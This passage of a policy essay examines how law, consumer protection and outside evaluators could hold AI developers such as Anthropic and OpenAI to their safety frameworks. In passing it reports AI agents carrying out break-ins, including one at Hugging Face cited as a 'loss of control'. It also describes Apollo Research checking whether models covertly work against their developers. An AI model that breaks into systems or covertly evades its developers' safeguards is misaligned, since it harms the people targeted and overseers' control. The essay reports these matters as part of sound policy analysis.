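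That dispute is better evidence of conviction, although a desire to keep the respect of staff could have led to the same refusal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive wrote in September that he had become convinced that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. The founders' voting control would let him and his colleagues act on such a belief even if shareholders objected. But the company has also dropped or loosened expensive promises. thezvi writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes does not, and is sometimes left with little choice by circumstances.

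Amodei treats conviction and reputation as compatible. His strategy of a "race to the top" depends on responsible practices attracting staff, and sometimes customers and press attention, so that other companies copy them. He intends safety to benefit the company, and if it does, Anthropic has a reason to keep its promises even when its leaders' beliefs weaken. But good conduct that brings praise also reveals little about what the company would do without it. Anthropic first disclosed the training delay deep in a list of business risks, where it could expect little credit. Tech Trenches describes the later essay as the same fact repackaged for the public. A company may delay training for its own reasons and later seek credit for doing so.

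OpenAI probably stopped mainly because its models were not fit to release, and Anthropic probably acted from some mixture of belief, self-interest and concern for its reputation. The evidence is not enough to establish more exactly how much each motive mattered. Both companies explained their own decisions, and each had an interest in the explanation it gave.

The effect of scale has also not yet been tested in the hardest case, which is withdrawing a model that businesses already rely on. Lock-in and computing contracts would matter most then, but OpenAI shelved a model it had not released, and Anthropic delayed one it had not trained. At its third-quarter rate of sales, six weeks without any revenue would cost Anthropic nearly $8 billion while most of its computing bills continued, and its customers would suffer as well. Withdrawing a single model would cost less, because some customers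 would switch to an older Claude, but others would go to a competitor and might not come back.

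## What changes when law and outside reviewers stand behind the promise?

For their first two years, safety frameworks held developers to little beyond what reputation and self-interest already required. That changed on 1 January 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect. The act requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so the state can enforce commitments that companies wrote for themselves. It sets no capability thresholds or safeguards of its own.

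### What the laws require

SB 53's framework duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new text with a justification. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate of sales. Gallagher thinks the penalty is too small to deter companies of the size the law covers.

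New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely copies California's duties on frameworks. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. OpenAI named it as a model for federal law in June 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

The European Union's code of practice, by contrast, is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which binds every company that sells such models in the EU and carries large fines. Signatories must also address the dangers of weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

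| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework | Large developers | Large developers | Signatories with the most capable models |
| Review | At least yearly | As in California | At least yearly |
| After a material change | Publish the text and a justification within 30 days | As in California | Send it to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a log of what changed and why |
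| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

### A developer deletes its duty to pause

Suppose Northmere, the invented developer from earlier, promises in its framework to stop training any model whose safeguards are inadequate, then deletes that promise on 1 March.

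California's act would give Northmere until the end of the month to publish the new text and its reasons for the change. The act sets no standard for judging those reasons, so "our competitors have not stopped" would probably be enough. The public might learn of the change weeks after it took effect, which is later than Anthropic's own policy allows. New York's act would have much the same effect from 2027.

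If Northmere was already training an inadequately protected model in February, it broke the law that month, and the deletion does not change that. The same conduct is lawful from March on.

In Europe, Northmere would have to send the AI Office its new framework and an explanation. It could delete the sentence there too, but the deletion would achieve less, because the code, which Northmere cannot edit, lets signatories go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. Northmere writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and could loosen them, but the AI Office can question the result.

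None of these texts forbids the deletion. The two American acts penalize a company for breaching its framework but hardly at all for revising it, so a company that expects to fall short has a new reason to revise early.

### The incentive to promise less

A company that can be fined for missing a promise will also be careful about what it promises. Suppose Northmere expects to manage 100 hours of expert testing for nine models out of ten, and at least 60 hours for every model. It might promise 100 hours if nobody could enforce the promise, but under SB 53 its lawyers will suggest 60, even if the staff still mean to do 100 whenever they can. Testing doesn't get worse at first, but when a release runs late, the law holds the company only to the 60 hours it promised.

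Anthropic has split its promises in this way. It supported SB 53, but shortly before the act took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. The detailed commitments stayed in the voluntary policy. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company quoted by Mowshowitz, adds that the legal document contains nothing binding on models that Anthropic uses only internally.

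Anthropic says it has two documents because its policy concerns the very worst outcomes, such as threats to human existence, while SB 53 starts at harms such as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from one incident. That explains why the company might want a second text but not why the second text should be weaker. Amodei replied to Calvin that the company needed the flexibility. He has a point, since the voluntary policy is full of procedures and deadlines, and under SB 53 a late report could become a legal violation.

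Anthropic dropped its duty to pause on 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The act requires developers to justify changes, but that requirement apparently did not apply here because the duty to pause was in Anthropic's voluntary policy. Anthropic published its reasons anyway. In his post on Amodei's second essay, thezvi concludes that a company can submit one set of promises for the law and keep another "for real".

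Legal requirements can also add to a developer's commitments. The EU code names manipulation and loss of control, so OpenAI had to add both to its commitments in May 2026. A law that prescribes some of the content leaves developers less room to publish a thin document than one that only requires them to publish commitments of their choice and follow them.

Deciding who should write the content is difficult. Gallagher reports that Dean Ball sees the open wording of SB 53 as a strength because AI changes too fast for lawmakers to define good practice. Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write technical standards, but she would not leave them to the companies either. She points to accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government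 sets the goals and licensed private bodies compete to work out how to meet them.

### When a broken promise is deception

American consumer law covers some promises that SB 53 does not, including voluntary ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

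The FTC has used this power for years against companies that broke their own privacy policies, which are also voluntary and can be rewritten. In 2004 it charged Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, with renting out customers' personal details after promising not to. The company had then rewritten its policy and applied the new version to data it had collected under the old one, which the FTC also treated as unlawful. A company may change its promise for the future, but it can face legal action if it applies the change to people who dealt with it under the earlier terms.

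Safety commitments fit this law less well than privacy policies do. A privacy promise concerns the customer's own data, whereas a promise about biological weapons mostly protects people who never bought anything. The FTC would have to argue that buyers cared about the promise when they chose the product. Staff who took a job because of Anthropic's pledge to pause may have relied on it far more than any customer, but they did not do so as consumers. Hedges such as "aim" and "may" in a commitment also make it harder to show that anyone was misled.

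xAI's limit on lying would be an easier case than most, because it was a number and the company released a model that exceeded it. But xAI published the model's score as well, and could say that it hid nothing.

When the FTC wins a first case of this kind, it usually gets an order rather than a fine, but breaking the order does carry fines. Facebook accepted a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating the terms.

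On 30 September 2026, Reuters reported that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that it had been under way for weeks. Such investigations can end without charges. California went further and sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety.

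### What Anthropic lets outsiders check

A fine or a lawsuit requires someone to notice the breach. Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside check, which ask different questions.

About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This review does not assess whether the company's judgements were right. A reviewer could therefore confirm that a Risk Report came out on time with the proper signatures, even if the report badly underestimated a danger.

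External reviews of the Risk Reports cover the reasoning. Reviewers receive a nearly unredacted report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They can say whether the redactions in the public version are fair and criticise how Anthropic treated them as reviewers, as long as they don't disclose confidential information. A reviewing organisation cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice.

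In an early review of this kind, METR assessed Anthropic using existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. All of this came from Anthropic, so METR depended on the company to answer fully and to know which documents mattered.

Embedded evaluators work inside the company, so they are supposed to depend less on what it chooses to share. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, who can observe models during training, talk to staff and check whether the company is keeping its commitments. Amodei promised this kind of access in September 2026, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

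Among outside reviewers, METR's team is the furthest along. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was cut. In November, METR used these rights to disclose that most of its best evidence was missing from its published study.

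Anthropic is setting up three tiers of outside evaluators, with METR in the top one. Those in the middle tier will also be able to publish without approval, but will see less than METR. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) also names Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards.

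The obvious weakness of outside review is its funding. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic pays the firm, and that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. METR took no fee for its November study, so its funding is less of a concern. But Anthropic still chose METR, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism.

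### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI named its assessors on 16 November.

| Assessor | Task | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may interview |
| METR | Two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
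| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Studying the inside of models during training, to find and fix faults | OpenAI's own researchers are its main audience |

These respected organisations have much less access than an employee does. If someone at OpenAI who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read internal Slack messages. She adds that interviews matter because outsiders learn from employees what they are missing. An employee with doubts about a safety test is also less likely to raise them if the company has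 arranged the meeting.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the research teams and can withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property.

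One term in the contract makes these limits less harmful. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the organisation may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, so readers of its report will be able to see how much of OpenAI the report covers. Without that right, a favourable report on a small part of the company could be mistaken for a favourable report on all of it.

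Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but says it does not meet Altman's September pledge. He notes that OpenAI tied the programme to the weaker White House accord and did not mention the pledge. Altman could still fulfil the pledge later, since OpenAI calls the programme a first phase.

### Does watching a company make it keep its word?

In the earlier reputation example, a company loses 10 a year if others notice a breach, others notice half of all breaches, and the company turns down gains of up to 45 from breaking its promise. A fine of 20 for each detected breach would raise that limit to 55. Without a fine, reviewers who raised the chance of detection from 50 to 80 percent would raise the limit to 72. Combining the two would raise it to 88. On these numbers, giving reviewers access to the company deters breaches more than a modest fine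 does. But reviewers can detect a breach only if the promise is specific enough to break and the company has not already removed it.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied how surveillance affected real promises at American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some facilities had committed to police themselves under a federal programme that reduced penalties for companies that found and reported their own violations. Short and Toffel examined which of these facilities went on to comply better with the law and which had made only a symbolic commitment.

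Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Facilities with a poor record were less likely to follow through. So were those that had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions, perhaps because they wanted to placate the regulator more than to change. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

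Their study followed facilities that differed in many ways, so some of the pattern may come from causes they could not measure. The inspectors also worked for a government that could punish pollution violations, whereas METR can only publish. Still, the study shows what happened when facilities were inspected, while King and Lenox studied chemical companies that had promised to improve with nobody checking. It also suggests that evaluators inside two companies will have less effect than evaluators inside all of them, because part of the effect came from scrutiny of competitors. And it gives some reason to doubt commitments companies made in autumn 2026 while facing investigations over their agents' break-ins.

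### The accord and the proposed laws

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The companies pledged to strengthen their internal controls and to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord has no legal force. A company that appoints an evaluator with narrow access can plausibly claim to have complied.

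California has begun to regulate AI auditors. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) describes two acts that became law on 9 September. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for recognising independent organisations that can assess AI risks, but does not oblige developers to hire them. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, with rules on independence and record-keeping. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits that AB 1405 covers.

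WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a stronger bill before Congress, the Frontier Act, introduced in July by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill would have the Commerce Department license independent assessors. The department could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the government could impose civil or criminal penalties on a company that disobeyed.

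Both companies have lobbied for versions of their own. OpenAI's June blueprint would require a federal agency to evaluate the most capable models, but the agency could only recommend safeguards, not block a release. The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in the autumn, was a variation on the Frontier Act that would also have overridden much state law. Calvin objected that the bill set a very high bar for the government to stop a dangerous deployment.

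Amodei took a stronger position on 30 November. Mathur lists the five principles he proposed for legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
- Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside the companies.
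- A much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help to build its successors.
- No company could train or deploy a model past certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

In passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei adds that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can add to, and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued for negligence. The first position goes against the draft his company had circulated weeks earlier.

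His last principle resembles the duty that Anthropic deleted in February, but the law would impose it on every American developer at once. Nobody would then gain by ignoring it, and no company could remove it by amending its own policy. This fits Anthropic's argument for the deletion, that it could not hold back alone. The principle also requires little of Anthropic until a law passes.

OpenAI's statement of the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, is further from legislation. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman set out the shared standards described earlier, without naming anyone to enforce them. They say OpenAI now makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable rules, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They also write that the company would rather never build superintelligence than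 surrender human control over the future, and that every leading developer should promise the same. The September proposal that Diario TI describes had asked Congress for mandatory rules, so OpenAI presumably still wants them.

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded on social media to Amodei's essay by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). thezvi supports most of Amodei's list but doubts that a law could define a risk report well enough to stop an unwilling company from gaming it. The power to block a model would matter more than the reports, but Washington has been least willing to grant that power. Trump dismissed the companies' calls for regulation in September, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that Congress should not rush.
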